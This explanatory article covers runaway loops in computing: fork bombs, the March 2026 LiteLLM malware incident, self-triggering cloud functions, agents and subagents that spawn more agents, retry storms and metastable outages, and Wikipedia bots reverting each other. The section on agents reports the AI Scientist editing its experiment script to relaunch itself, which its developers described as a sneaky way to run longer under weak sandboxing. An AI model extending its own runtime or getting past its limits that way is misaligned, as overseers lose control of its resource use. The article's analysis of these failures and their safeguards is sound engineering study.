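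TFTP programs could already recognise duplicates, but the bug made them respond to them. The fix was to ignore the duplicates. AT&T's switches would have gained little from detecting duplicates, because each recovery message reported a new recovery.

Servers that exchange errors could detect duplicate messages, but doing so is awkward. Each server would have to record what it had received from each address, and a legitimate client may repeat a request because the first answer was lost. Some loops also pass through several kinds of message before they repeat, so recording only the last message would not be enough.

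Pan and colleagues suggest a check that needs no memory. Every UDP message carries two port numbers, which identify the sending and receiving programs. Servers use fixed ports, such as 53 for DNS, while an ordinary client picks a temporary one. In a loop between servers, both ports are fixed, so a server could ignore any message that comes from another server's port. The check would also block some legitimate traffic, because some time servers use the fixed NTP port to contact each other, and some older DNS servers send their requests from port 53.

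## Programs that keep starting new copies of themselves

A fork bomb is a program whose copies keep starting more copies. It needs neither a network nor a second program. The name comes from "fork", the operation a Unix program uses to duplicate itself.

### How one process becomes 32,768

A process is one run of a program. When one process starts another, the operating system gives the new process a number, some memory and an entry in a list called the process table. The process that started it is the parent, and the new one is its child. This happens constantly in normal use. A shell, the program that reads typed commands, starts a child for most commands, and the operating system removes the child's entry after it finishes.

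Suppose a program does nothing except start two copies of itself and wait. One process becomes 3, then 7, then 15, and after n rounds there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If the system allows 32,768 processes, the traditional limit on Linux, the program is one process short of the limit after 14 rounds. In another version, every process keeps running and starts one copy per round, so the total doubles each time. It reaches the limit after 15 rounds (2¹⁵ = 32,768), which takes 0.15 seconds if each round lasts a hundredth of a second.

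A larger table gains very little time. One with 128 times as many places, about 4.2 million, would last for only seven more doublings.

In practice, the copies soon compete for the processor, which slows them down, and memory may run out before the process table is full. *Fork bomb* describes a test on Linux in which the shell stopped responding for a few seconds. When memory ran short, Linux began ending processes to free some, and the system recovered. A computer with plenty of memory and a small process table could fill the table first and stay stuck.

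### Why ending single processes does not help

In many fork bombs, each copy keeps trying to start another even when the process table is full. If the user ends one process, one of the thousands of remaining copies fills the free place with a new one. Acting before the table fills is no easier. When each copy starts two more, the user has to end over half of the new copies in every round, before they start their own, to bring m (the average number of new copies per copy that survive to start their own) below 1.

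The user may be unable to run a command to stop the processes, since most commands need a new process. yhc509's *Malware Ran on My Mac Today* describes more than a thousand Python processes on a computer that could no longer open a new shell. The parent processes of most of them had already ended. A child process can keep running after its parent ends, so there was no single parent process that the user could have ended to stop the rest.

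An administrator who already has a shell open can stop the program by pausing every copy before ending any of them. Paused copies keep their places in the process table but can't start new copies. Restarting the computer also empties the table.

A per-user limit caps how many processes one user can run. With a limit of 2,048, a fork bomb that doubles each round stops growing after 11 rounds and leaves about 30,000 of the 32,768 places free. An administrator can then log in under another account and end all of the affected user's processes.

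The limit protects other people on the machine, but the affected user still cannot start new processes. *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes how Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, used up its owner's process limit by leaving behind thousands of zombies, which are processes that have ended but still have an entry in the process table. Claude Code then could not start even a small program that lists processes, and it filled the screen with error messages. The owner compared this to a fork bomb, but zombies cannot start new processes, so something else kept the number growing.

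### Pranks and accidents

People sometimes set off fork bombs on purpose. In the discussion of offbyone42's *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, one commenter recalls freezing a university administrator's machine to prove that ordinary accounts could do damage. Another gave a fellow student an account on his computer, and the student scheduled a fork bomb to run at 3 a.m. every day.

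An accidental fork bomb is usually a useful program in which one step starts the program again. For example, someone might write a script that prints a heading and runs the standard command "date", then save the script as "date". If the system finds the script before the standard command, the script starts itself. Each copy starts only one more, so m is 1, but the copies pile up because each waits for the next to finish. If the script ran the command twice at the same time, the number of new copies would double each round.

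A commenter called viccis made a fork bomb with a Python program that divided its work among several worker processes. Windows has no fork operation, so Python prepared each worker by loading the program's file again. The file contained the instruction to create workers but no check to limit that instruction to the original process, so every worker created its own set. With eight workers per set, the fifth round alone would start 32,768 new processes.

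### The fork bomb that exposed a theft

On 24 March 2026, a fork bomb revealed an attack on users of LiteLLM, a package that lets Python programs use language models from many providers. *Incident Report* (2026), published by PyPI, the public repository that distributes Python packages, traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through another compromised tool, Trivy. The attackers used the token to publish versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

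FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, explains the mechanism. One version contained a start-up file, which Python reads whenever it starts:

1. A Python program starts, and Python reads the file.
2. The file starts a second Python process to run the malware.
3. The second process reads the same file and starts a third, and so on.

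These steps alone give an m of 1. The growth became exponential because the malware also ran its password collector as a separate Python process, which read the file too. Each malware process therefore led to two new processes, and each collector led to one. If every process takes the same time to start, the number of new processes per round is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. Each number is the sum of the previous two, and m settles at about 1.6. If none of the processes ended, the total would reach about 11,000 after 18 rounds.

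An engineer at FutureSearch saw about that many on his laptop. According to the timeline in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the attackers uploaded the package at 10:52 UTC, and the engineer's code editor, Cursor, downloaded it six minutes later for a plug-in. He forced a restart at 11:09, which interrupted the malware as it was installing itself permanently and left an empty file. FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02.

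The company calls the fork bomb a bug in the malware. Without that bug, the theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Another victim, yhc509, came to the same conclusion.

The cause was hard to recognise. When the engineer asked Claude Code to investigate, it first attributed the problem to a runaway session of Claude Code. It also suggested adding a limit of 2,048 processes to the shell's settings. That limit applies only to programs started from that shell, so it might not have affected Cursor.

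Restarting the computer stopped the running processes but left the start-up file on the disk. The FutureSearch engineer set off the malware again by reopening Cursor. yhc509 restarted three or four times, but the computer froze again every time they launched Claude Code, which had a plug-in that used LiteLLM. Deleting the package and its stored copies fixed the problem permanently.

### Functions that trigger themselves in the cloud

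A cloud function can trigger itself through the files it saves. Suppose a function on AWS Lambda makes a small version of every picture uploaded to a storage area. If it saves the small picture in the same area, the new file triggers the function again, and it makes a small version of the small version. Each run triggers one more, so m is 1. If the function saves each picture in two sizes, m is 2. Saving the results in a different area prevents the loop.

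AWS's loop detection stops a chain after about 16 rounds. It launched in July 2023 for loops that pass through AWS's queue and notification services (AWS, 2023), and AWS later extended it to loops that pass through storage. The detection is free and on by default, but it works only if the function sends its events with a recent version of AWS's programming library.

Retries after an error do not add to the count, according to AWS's developer blog. When a function receives several messages in one batch, Lambda uses the highest count among them and drops the whole batch if that count exceeds 16, so one looping message can cause Lambda to drop unrelated messages too.

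The counter measures only the length of a chain, not the number of branches. If each run starts one new run (m = 1), the function runs about 16 times before the cut-off. With m = 2, it can run 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 times, and with m = 3, about 21.5 million times. The customer's limit on simultaneous runs would only slow such a loop.

The start-up Milkie Way received a bill of this kind in March 2020. It was testing a program on Google's Cloud Run, a service that adds copies of a customer's program as requests increase. The program read web pages and sent the service a new request for each link it found. It did not check whether it had already read a page, so pages that linked to each other could keep the requests going.

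The founder's account is titled *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, a rate of $10 a second. Electropages' *How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill* (2021) gives a slightly higher total. The team had chosen a free plan, set a budget of $7 and assumed the free services would stop at their daily limits. Instead, Google automatically upgraded the account for Firebase, a platform the program also used. The team noticed a warning about the upgrade two hours into the test. A full process table would have stopped the growth on a single computer, but the provider raised the limit when the program reached it.

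### Agents that start agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a shell. Such an agent can write a program that starts new copies of itself, even if nobody asked for one. An early case involved the AI Scientist, a system for automated machine-learning research that Sakana AI and university researchers presented in August 2024. The system wrote and edited the code for its experiments, and in one run it added a command that made the experiment script start itself again. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on the system, reports an uncontrolled increase in Python processes that a person eventually had to stop.

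*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the change, a call to the Python function "os.system", which runs a command and waits for it to finish. With one such call per script, each copy would have waited for the next, so the number of processes would have grown steadily, like the copies of the misnamed "date" script, instead of doubling.

The developers presented the change as one of the system's "sneaky ways" to run for longer and improve its chance of success. A simpler explanation is that the model misread its instructions, which said that the system would run the experiment's command after each change. The model may have taken this to mean that the script should contain the command. The added line would be the same in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

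Accounts of the safeguards also differ. The 2024 paper says that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separation from the rest of the computer, while the developers' account in *AI Finds A Way* mentions a controlled sandbox and a two-hour time limit. A time limit that ends only the first process would not necessarily stop the processes it had started. Either way, a limit on the number of processes would have contained the script.

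In 2026, a user called offbyone42 caused a loop of this kind through his Claude Code settings. Claude Code can run a command, known as a hook, whenever a session starts or ends. He had a hook that summarised each conversation at the end of the session, but it did not always run, so he added another at the start of each session to catch the conversations the first had missed. According to a summary of *Accidentally created my first fork bomb with Claude Code*, the new hook started two more sessions in the background, and each of these ran the hook again.

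He left the computer at 2 a.m. and came back at 11 a.m. to find it hot and unresponsive, with hundreds of sessions running. Eight rounds are enough to produce 511 sessions, so the growth probably took minutes and the computer was stuck for most of the night. The bill was about $600, and it would have been higher if each session had needed less memory, because more of them would have fit on the computer.

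He deleted the hook and now makes the summaries in a separate batch job. A marker could also have stopped the loop, because a process can pass settings to the processes it starts. The hook would have set the marker before starting a session and done nothing if the marker was already set. AWS's counter works similarly but allows 16 rounds.

Coding agents can also start helpers, called subagents, for parts of a task. Their makers have limited how many levels of subagents can form and how many can run at once. Anthropic's *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) announced that subagents in Claude Code could start their own subagents, with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", but described no actual runaway. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), a July release turned this nesting off by default and allowed 20 subagents at once, so that a single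 message could not start an unlimited number. Claude Code now allows nesting again, to three levels, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Create custom subagents*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, allows one level by default, and OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that a higher setting can turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out".

The number of levels matters a great deal if each agent starts several others. The last column below assumes that the main agent and every subagent above the lowest level start three subagents each:

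| Default settings | Levels | Limit at one time | Subagents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, June 2026 | 5 | none announced | 363 |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Code, current | 3 | 20 | 39 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 threads | 3 |

Anthropic allows 20 subagents to run at once but sets no maximum for a whole session, so new ones can start as others finish. It also does not enforce the limit of 20 in a mode called ultracode. Anthropic's limits would not have stopped offbyone42's fork bomb, because they apply to subagents within one session and his hook started new sessions.

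Claude Code refuses to start a subagent when 20 are already running, and the error message includes an instruction not to retry. Without that instruction, the model might keep repeating the request while the limit still applied.

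## Retries that keep an overloaded service down

Retrying a failed request works well when the failure is brief. But if a service is failing because it has too many requests, each retry adds another. In a simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, a server was still overloaded ten minutes after a spike in demand because of such retries. The client (the sender of the requests) can be another program, a person who reloads a slow web page, or a language-model agent that keeps resubmitting a job.

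Load is the work that arrives each second, and capacity is the work that the service can do each second. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) measures both in units of work because some requests take more work than others. A service with a capacity of 100 units a second can process 100 requests a second that need one unit each, or 50 that need two. Goodput is the useful work the service completes each second, and it can be far lower than capacity. A server that spends all its time on requests whose senders have given up has a goodput of zero.

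### How one request becomes 64

Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, and the client retries up to k times. The first attempt always takes place. The second takes place only if the first fails, which has probability p, and the third only if both fail, which has probability p². The expected number of attempts is

1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ = (1 − pᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − p).

If every attempt fails, p is 1 and the sum on the left is k + 1. With three retries, the numbers are:

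| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts per request |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.88 |
| 90% | 3.44 |
| 100% | 4 |

This is the sum for a dying chain of messages, with m equal to p and a cut-off after k retries. Each failed attempt triggers at most one retry, so a single request can't multiply like a fork bomb. The load grows because every new request brings its own short chain of attempts.

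The number of requests grows much faster when several layers of a service retry. A script on a web page may call a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which queries a database. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book on running large services, considers what happens if all three callers make up to four attempts per request. If every attempt fails, one click leads to four calls to the front end, 16 to the back end and 64 database queries.

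### Why the overload outlasts its cause

In a real service, p depends on the load. More load makes more attempts fail, and retrying them adds to the load. Google gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. In the first second, 100 requests fail. Clients retry them in the next second, so 10,200 requests arrive and 200 fail. In the third second, 300 fail.

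Demand in this example is higher than capacity, so the server would be overloaded even without retries. If demand then falls to 9,000, whether the server recovers depends partly on how much work it spends on requests that fail, according to Google.

Suppose a server can do 100 units of work a second. It receives 60 new requests a second, each of which takes one unit to serve, and clients retry up to three times. If every attempt fails, 240 requests arrive each second. If rejecting a request takes a tenth of a unit, rejecting all 240 would take 24 units and leave 76 for real work. That is more than the 60 the server needs, so it recovers. If a rejection takes half a unit, rejecting all 240 would take 120 units, so the server can use its whole capacity on rejections and stay overloaded.

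Timeouts waste even more of the server's capacity. If a request waits in the queue until its sender has given up, and the server then processes it anyway, the failed request takes as much work as a successful one.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for overloads that persist in this way, and included retries as one example. Suppose a database can handle 300 queries a second and its clients retry each failed query once. When the database falls behind, its answers arrive too late to be useful.

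Retries can keep the database overloaded only when new queries exceed 150 a second, half its capacity. At 140 a second, even a complete failure produces only 280 attempts a second, so the database catches up as soon as the cause of the failure is gone. At 200 a second, the database normally has a third of its capacity to spare, but a network fault that makes every query fail for a while raises the load to 400 attempts a second. The database falls behind, every answer is late, and clients retry every query, so the load stays at 400 after the network is working again.

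Huang and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly took away most of the main server's processing power, with these results:

| Processing power removed | Duration | New requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
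| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, client attempts peaked at about 20,000 a second, while goodput fell by around 90% to 600 a second. Full processing power returned after ten seconds, but the database was still failing when the test ended several minutes later. The researchers show one run for each setting, so chance may explain part of the difference between the nine-second and ten-second results.

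### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. In the stable state, load is low enough that the system recovers from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system works normally, but a large enough disturbance can push it into the metastable failure state, where it stays overloaded even after the disturbance ends.

Engineers already knew these failures by names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems are well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

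Huang and colleagues added a formula for the border between stable and vulnerable:

stable limit = normal capacity / (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity).

If clients retry each failed request up to three times, load can grow fourfold, so the highest safe load is a quarter of normal capacity. If overload also halves capacity, the highest safe load is an eighth. If retries are unlimited, load can grow without bound, so no load is safe.

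Few operators stay below the limit, because staying there would leave most of their equipment idle. Above the limit, the danger depends on the size and duration of the disturbance, as the MongoDB runs illustrate. Engineers often have to guess how close they are to a failure, although *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) offers models and simulators for predicting it.

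Huang and colleagues also sort the failures by how they start and what sustains them. The trigger either raises the load, as when a celebrity posts a baby picture, or reduces the capacity, as when a rack of servers fails. The sustaining effect likewise either adds load or reduces capacity. This gives four combinations:

| Trigger | Sustained by extra load | Sustained by lost capacity |
|---|---|---|
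| More load | Retries at Spotify, 2013 | Memory clean-up at Twitter |
| Less capacity | Retries in the MongoDB test | A cache that stays empty |

The two cases in the right-hand column don't need retries. At Twitter, engineers tested a service by raising its load, which peaked after about 48 minutes. Queued requests took up memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, the routine search for memory it no longer needs. This left less time for requests, and the queue grew. An hour after the peak, the load was over 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue was over 50% longer and more requests were failing. The service recovered only after a restart. The Twitter data show only a correlation, but the researchers then reproduced the loop in a small test program.

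A cache is a fast store of recent answers. If a database can handle 300 requests a second, a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the whole system handle 3,000. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, and most time out. The application adds an answer to the cache only if it arrives in time, so the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded. Huang and colleagues tested this and counted a system as failed if it had not recovered within an hour. They expect many such systems to recover eventually, because an occasional answer arrives in time to be cached.

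### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies and found 21 metastable failures. The Twitter case brought their total to 22, across 11 organisations. By their count, metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade.

Retries helped sustain 12 of the 21 publicly reported failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and many incidents had more than one trigger. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM in June 2021 lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by dropping requests. In other cases, they restarted servers, which clears the queues, or changed a policy, such as the number of retries allowed.

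The survey can't show how common metastable failures are among all outages. Companies tend to publish reports on severe incidents, and the researchers selected reports that showed signs of metastability. One of those signs was the need to reduce load, so the 55% figure partly reflects how they chose the cases. They also used their judgement where reports lacked detail, and they marked several cases as only plausible. One of the 21 cases was a 2020 failure of an Apache Cassandra database that was running at only 10% to 30% of its capacity. It ended by itself once its trigger was gone, so it was not a metastable failure by the researchers' own definition.

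The survey gives better evidence of how engineers can misread these failures. In June 2014, a power loss led to an outage of SimpleDB, an AWS database. Its storage servers regularly contacted a locking service to confirm that they still belonged to the system. When that service became overloaded, the servers retried several times and then withdrew. Engineers concluded that the servers had stopped retrying too soon and should continue, but that change removed a limit on the load. In September 2015, storage servers for another AWS database, DynamoDB, kept retrying in a similar situation and kept the system down. Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests after an outage in 2013, and in the next outage the logging added work to every retry.

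### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in DynamoDB disrupted many services in AWS's Northern Virginia region for over 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a self-sustaining collapse after a trigger that was not itself a loop.

Client programs look up DynamoDB's network addresses through DNS. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan for these addresses, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, apply the plans independently. The failure happened in four steps:

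1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

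Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which program finishes first. The sequence ran only once, but the addresses stayed missing because the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could update. Engineers had to repair it by hand. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and they had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

By then, a second problem had built up in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Management programs keep a lease on each physical server and maintain it by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

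When DynamoDB returned, the management programs tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out. Each failed attempt queued another, which kept the programs too busy to complete the next ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". In Huang and colleagues' terms, the backlog of expired leases was a load spike, and repeated attempts sustained the overload. AWS did not publish the number of attempts, so how much they amplified the load is unknown.

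The engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m., they began to restrict incoming work and restart selected management programs. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish in time. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault was repaired, every server had a lease again. Other backlogs kept parts of AWS from working normally until the afternoon.

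AWS said it would test the lease recovery process at scale. It also said it would improve the system that distributes data within EC2 so that the system limits incoming work based on queue length.

### What each remedy changes

The load on a service is the number of new requests per second multiplied by the number of attempts per request. Engineers can reduce either number, or reduce the work the service does for each failed attempt.

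The simplest measure is to lower k. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a limit of three attempts per request, which keeps the load just below three times its normal level. In a service with several layers, Google retries only in the layer directly above the overloaded one, which would reduce the maximum in the three-layer example from 64 attempts to 4. That layer then returns the error "overloaded; don't retry" to the one above it. Claude Code returns a similar instruction to a model when too many subagents are running.

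A retry budget limits retries across all of a client's requests. At Google, a client retries only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. The client still retries a few failed requests, but in a large outage it doesn't retry most of them, so attempts per request stay at about 1.1 instead of approaching 3. With this budget, the database that can handle 300 queries a second would be stable up to about 270 new queries a second instead of 150.

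Another form of budget is the token bucket, which Brooker describes in a passage quoted in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022). For example, each success might add a tenth of a token to a bucket of limited size, and each retry might use a whole token. If nothing succeeds, the bucket soon runs empty and the retries stop. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists a retry quota among the default settings in the company's programming libraries.

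The same default settings include exponential backoff with jitter. With exponential backoff, the client waits longer before each retry, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter varies these waits randomly. Without it, clients that failed at the same moment would also retry at the same moment and cause another peak. Spreading out the attempts lowers p when such peaks cause the trouble.

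Backoff doesn't change k, however. If p stays near 1 and new requests keep arriving, the service eventually receives as many attempts per request as it would without backoff, but the delay gives it time to clear the queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues modelled a server that can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. During a pause in retries, it can clear five old requests per step, so a backlog of 500 would take 100 steps. They found that exponential backoff prevents the failure in this model, where the waits can keep growing until the server catches up. If a client caps its waits, the pause may be too short.

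A circuit breaker reduces the number of new requests that reach the service. After too many failures, the client stops sending requests for a while, then tries a few to see whether the service is working again. The pause gives the service time to recover, but it also blocks requests that would have succeeded. Brooker mentions that readers suggested blocking only the retries and letting first attempts through, which amounts to setting k to 0 during an outage.

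Google uses a more gradual method. Each client tracks how many requests it has made in the past two minutes and how many of them the service has accepted. Once the first number reaches twice the second, the client begins to reject some of its own requests before they reach the network. According to Google, servers then reject only about one request for each one they process, even in a severe overload.

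In load shedding, the server itself rejects some requests when it is too busy. A quick rejection takes less work than a request that times out after a long wait. In the earlier example of a server with 100 units of capacity, cutting the work per rejection from half a unit to a tenth was enough for recovery. The saving is small when the request itself takes very little work. Google notes that rejecting a simple memory lookup takes almost as much work as answering it.

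The server can also change which requests it handles first. Google suggests taking the newest request first, because someone who has waited ten seconds for a search result has probably reloaded the page. Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose serving new requests before retries, which prevents the failure in their model without the delays of backoff. Google's servers treat new requests and retries alike, which makes sense when only a few servers are overloaded, because a retry will probably reach one with spare capacity. The model has only one server, so every retry returns to it.

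### Faults that may never cause a failure

Huang and colleagues classify metastable failures by their effects on load and capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argued in 2026 that this classification describes the symptoms but not the cause. They distinguish a metastable fault, a weakness in how components fit together, from a metastable failure, which happens when the components act in an order that lets the weakness take over.

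One way to find a metastable fault is to give each component a number that measures how far it is from its goal and that its own actions never increase. For a server, this could be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can process in one step, and for a client, the number of unanswered requests above some threshold. The system has a metastable fault if its components form a circle in which each can raise the next one's number, or keep it from falling when it is already above zero.

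A server and a client that retries form such a circle, because retries lengthen the server's queue and answering repeats doesn't shorten the client's list. The researchers proved that a metastable failure requires this kind of fault, but a system can contain the fault for years without failing if helpful actions come first. Serving new requests before retries makes the circle harmless without removing it.

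The approach also covers failures whose connection to load and capacity is less obvious. At the gaming platform where the number of active servers oscillated, each active server was supposed to send regular signals, called heartbeats, to a management program. After some servers crashed, the others became overloaded and missed heartbeats. The manager treated them as crashed, ordered them to sleep and woke idle servers to replace them. Servers went to sleep quickly but woke slowly, so for a time even fewer were active, and these also became overloaded and missed heartbeats. The same happened to the replacements once they woke, and the cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

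The researchers' solution is to delay each order to sleep by more than the wake-up time plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10, a server must stay active for more than 70 seconds after the manager decides to replace it. They proved that this works in a model where overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. Real servers may need longer, because they first have to clear their queues.

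A similar oscillation occurred later in the AWS outage of October 2025. Automatic health checks failed on new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived, so the system removed working equipment from service, then returned it when the next check succeeded. These constant changes overloaded the health checks, which led to more removals. Because network settings were still delayed for much of that time, the loop had an outside cause and may not have been self-sustaining. Engineers stopped the removals at 9:36 a.m. by switching off the automatic response to failed checks. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail.

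## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia keeps a public record of every version of every page, so researchers can count how often its bots undo each other's edits, which nobody can do for all the world's autoresponders. Two teams published such counts in 2017, one concluding that bots designed to be helpful often conflict and the other that they hardly ever do.

### How two bots switch a page back and forth

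Wikipedia's bots do repetitive work, such as repairing links, adding dates to maintenance notices and undoing vandalism. They made about 15% of all edits in 2014, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues. Each bot has its own account and a human operator who is responsible for what it does. Many bots work through pages on a schedule, such as daily or every month or two, and change whatever doesn't fit their rules.

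Both teams found reverts, which are edits that return a page to an earlier version, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a page's full text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so if the seventh version of a page has the same hash as the fifth, the seventh edit undid the sixth. The method works in any language and on millions of pages, but it doesn't show why the text changed back.

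Two bots form a loop, even if neither detects the other, when each one's rules treat the other's output as a mistake. Suppose one bot checks a page every day and writes a link in a long form, while another visits once a month and shortens it. The day after each monthly visit, the daily bot restores the long form. Each revert leads to one more, and because the slower bot visits only once a month, the pair makes two reverts a month.

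### 105 reverts per bot

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They started with 6,627 accounts that looked like bots and kept 1,549 after checking their user pages. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average bot reverted other bots 24 times on German Wikipedia and 185 times on Portuguese Wikipedia.

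The gap between bots and people largely reflects how much bots edit. The paper notes that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's, and that the difference between German and Portuguese bots disappears after adjusting for the number of edits. Some of the publicity was less careful. A press release from the Oxford Internet Institute described 105 reverts against 3 as "three times the rate", but the correct figure is 35 times. Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* said that such bots revert each other "ad infinitum".

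The researchers based their case for conflict more on the pattern of reverts between two editors over time. When the editors were people, one usually did most of the reverting, typically at intervals of two minutes, a day or a year. Bots reverted each other more equally, typically about a month apart.

However, the researchers tracked each pair of bots across all articles combined. If one bot reverts another on the page about Estonia, and the second reverts the first on the page about Belarus, the reverts look reciprocal even though neither was a response to the other.

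Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. At the time, each article's text listed links to articles on the same subject in other languages. When someone renamed an article in one language, bots had to correct the lists in all the others. The same bots, including Xqbot and SieBot, did most of the reverting in every edition, often on the same articles, such as those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions' slightly different naming rules caused the disagreements.

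In early 2013, many editions began to take these links from Wikidata, a database that all editions share. The researchers therefore believed that the conflict they had observed had ended by the time they published.

### Most reverts get no answer

In a review in *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), Halfaker objected that the study had counted reverts without examining what the bots had changed. He and Geiger then examined those changes in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017), which analysed seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. Both researchers had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they had inside knowledge but also a personal interest in the result. They published their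 data and code so that others could check the work.

For English Wikipedia, they counted how many times the same two bots reverted each other on the same article:

| Reverts between the pair on one article | Total reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 228,198 | 93.2% |
| Two | 13,012 | 5.3% |
| More than two | 3,583 | 1.46% |

In the first row, the bot whose edit was undone never responded. Even if every later revert in the other rows was a reaction to the previous one, each revert led to only about 0.04 further reverts on average. If m were 0.04 everywhere, a chain of six reverts would probably not occur once in the whole record, yet some chains reached 41. The average combines very many pages where nothing followed with a few where m was 1.

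The reverts were also slow. On English Wikipedia, the median time between an edit and its revert was 138 days, and by 2016 it had risen to 299 days. A slow revert can still be part of a loop, but most of these had other causes.

### Why a revert need not be a conflict

One of the supposed fights that the press reported involved Xqbot and another bot, DarknessBot. Both fix double redirects. A redirect is a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the article itself. If someone renames the article, the old redirect leads to a second redirect, and a bot corrects it to point straight to the article. Geiger and Halfaker traced what happened to the redirect at "Japan-United States relations":

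1. In July 2008, an editor renamed the article to replace the hyphen with a longer dash. The old title became a redirect.
2. In February 2009, another editor put spaces around the dash. Within five hours, Xqbot pointed the redirect to the new title.
3. Later that year, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect to the title without spaces.

DarknessBot's edit restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced, so a program that compares hashes counts it as a revert. DarknessBot made 24 more such edits within minutes, one for each of the other redirects to the article. The two bots ran the same code for this task and were meant to produce the same result. A person's decision triggered each bot, and neither would have acted again unless someone renamed the article again.

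The move to Wikidata produced far more reverts of this harmless kind. Once Wikidata held the links between languages, the lists of links in the articles were redundant, and a bot called Addbot removed them. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, it reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February, and the volunteers who approve bots agreed within two days. He also sought approval from other language editions. Counting every revert as a conflict would make this the largest recorded case of one bot acting against others, even though it met no major objections.

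Reverts between bots in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. Addbot's total for March 2013 is higher than the figure for the whole year, presumably because it also edited pages other than articles. Reverts peaked in the year when bots removed the lists that had caused most of them, although Tsvetkova and colleagues had interpreted the rise up to 2010 as a sign that bots were not becoming more efficient.

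The clean-up also affects Geiger and Halfaker's own figures, since 41% of their English reverts are from 2013. Even if no bot had answered any of that year's reverts, 88.6% of the reverts in other years would still have gone unanswered, compared with 93.2% across all years. The main result therefore does not depend on the clean-up.

### Sorting reverts by their edit summaries

Geiger and Halfaker had hundreds of thousands of reverts, too many to read one by one, so they sorted them using edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes. English Wikipedia requires bots to describe their task in these notes. The researchers looked for phrases that identified a task, assigned all matching reverts to a type, and checked a random sample to see whether the bots had done that task. They repeated this process on the remaining reverts and ended up with more than 60 patterns.

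For the largest types, they drew samples of 1% of the reverts in each language, and for smaller types 100 reverts. In English articles, the reverts divided as follows:

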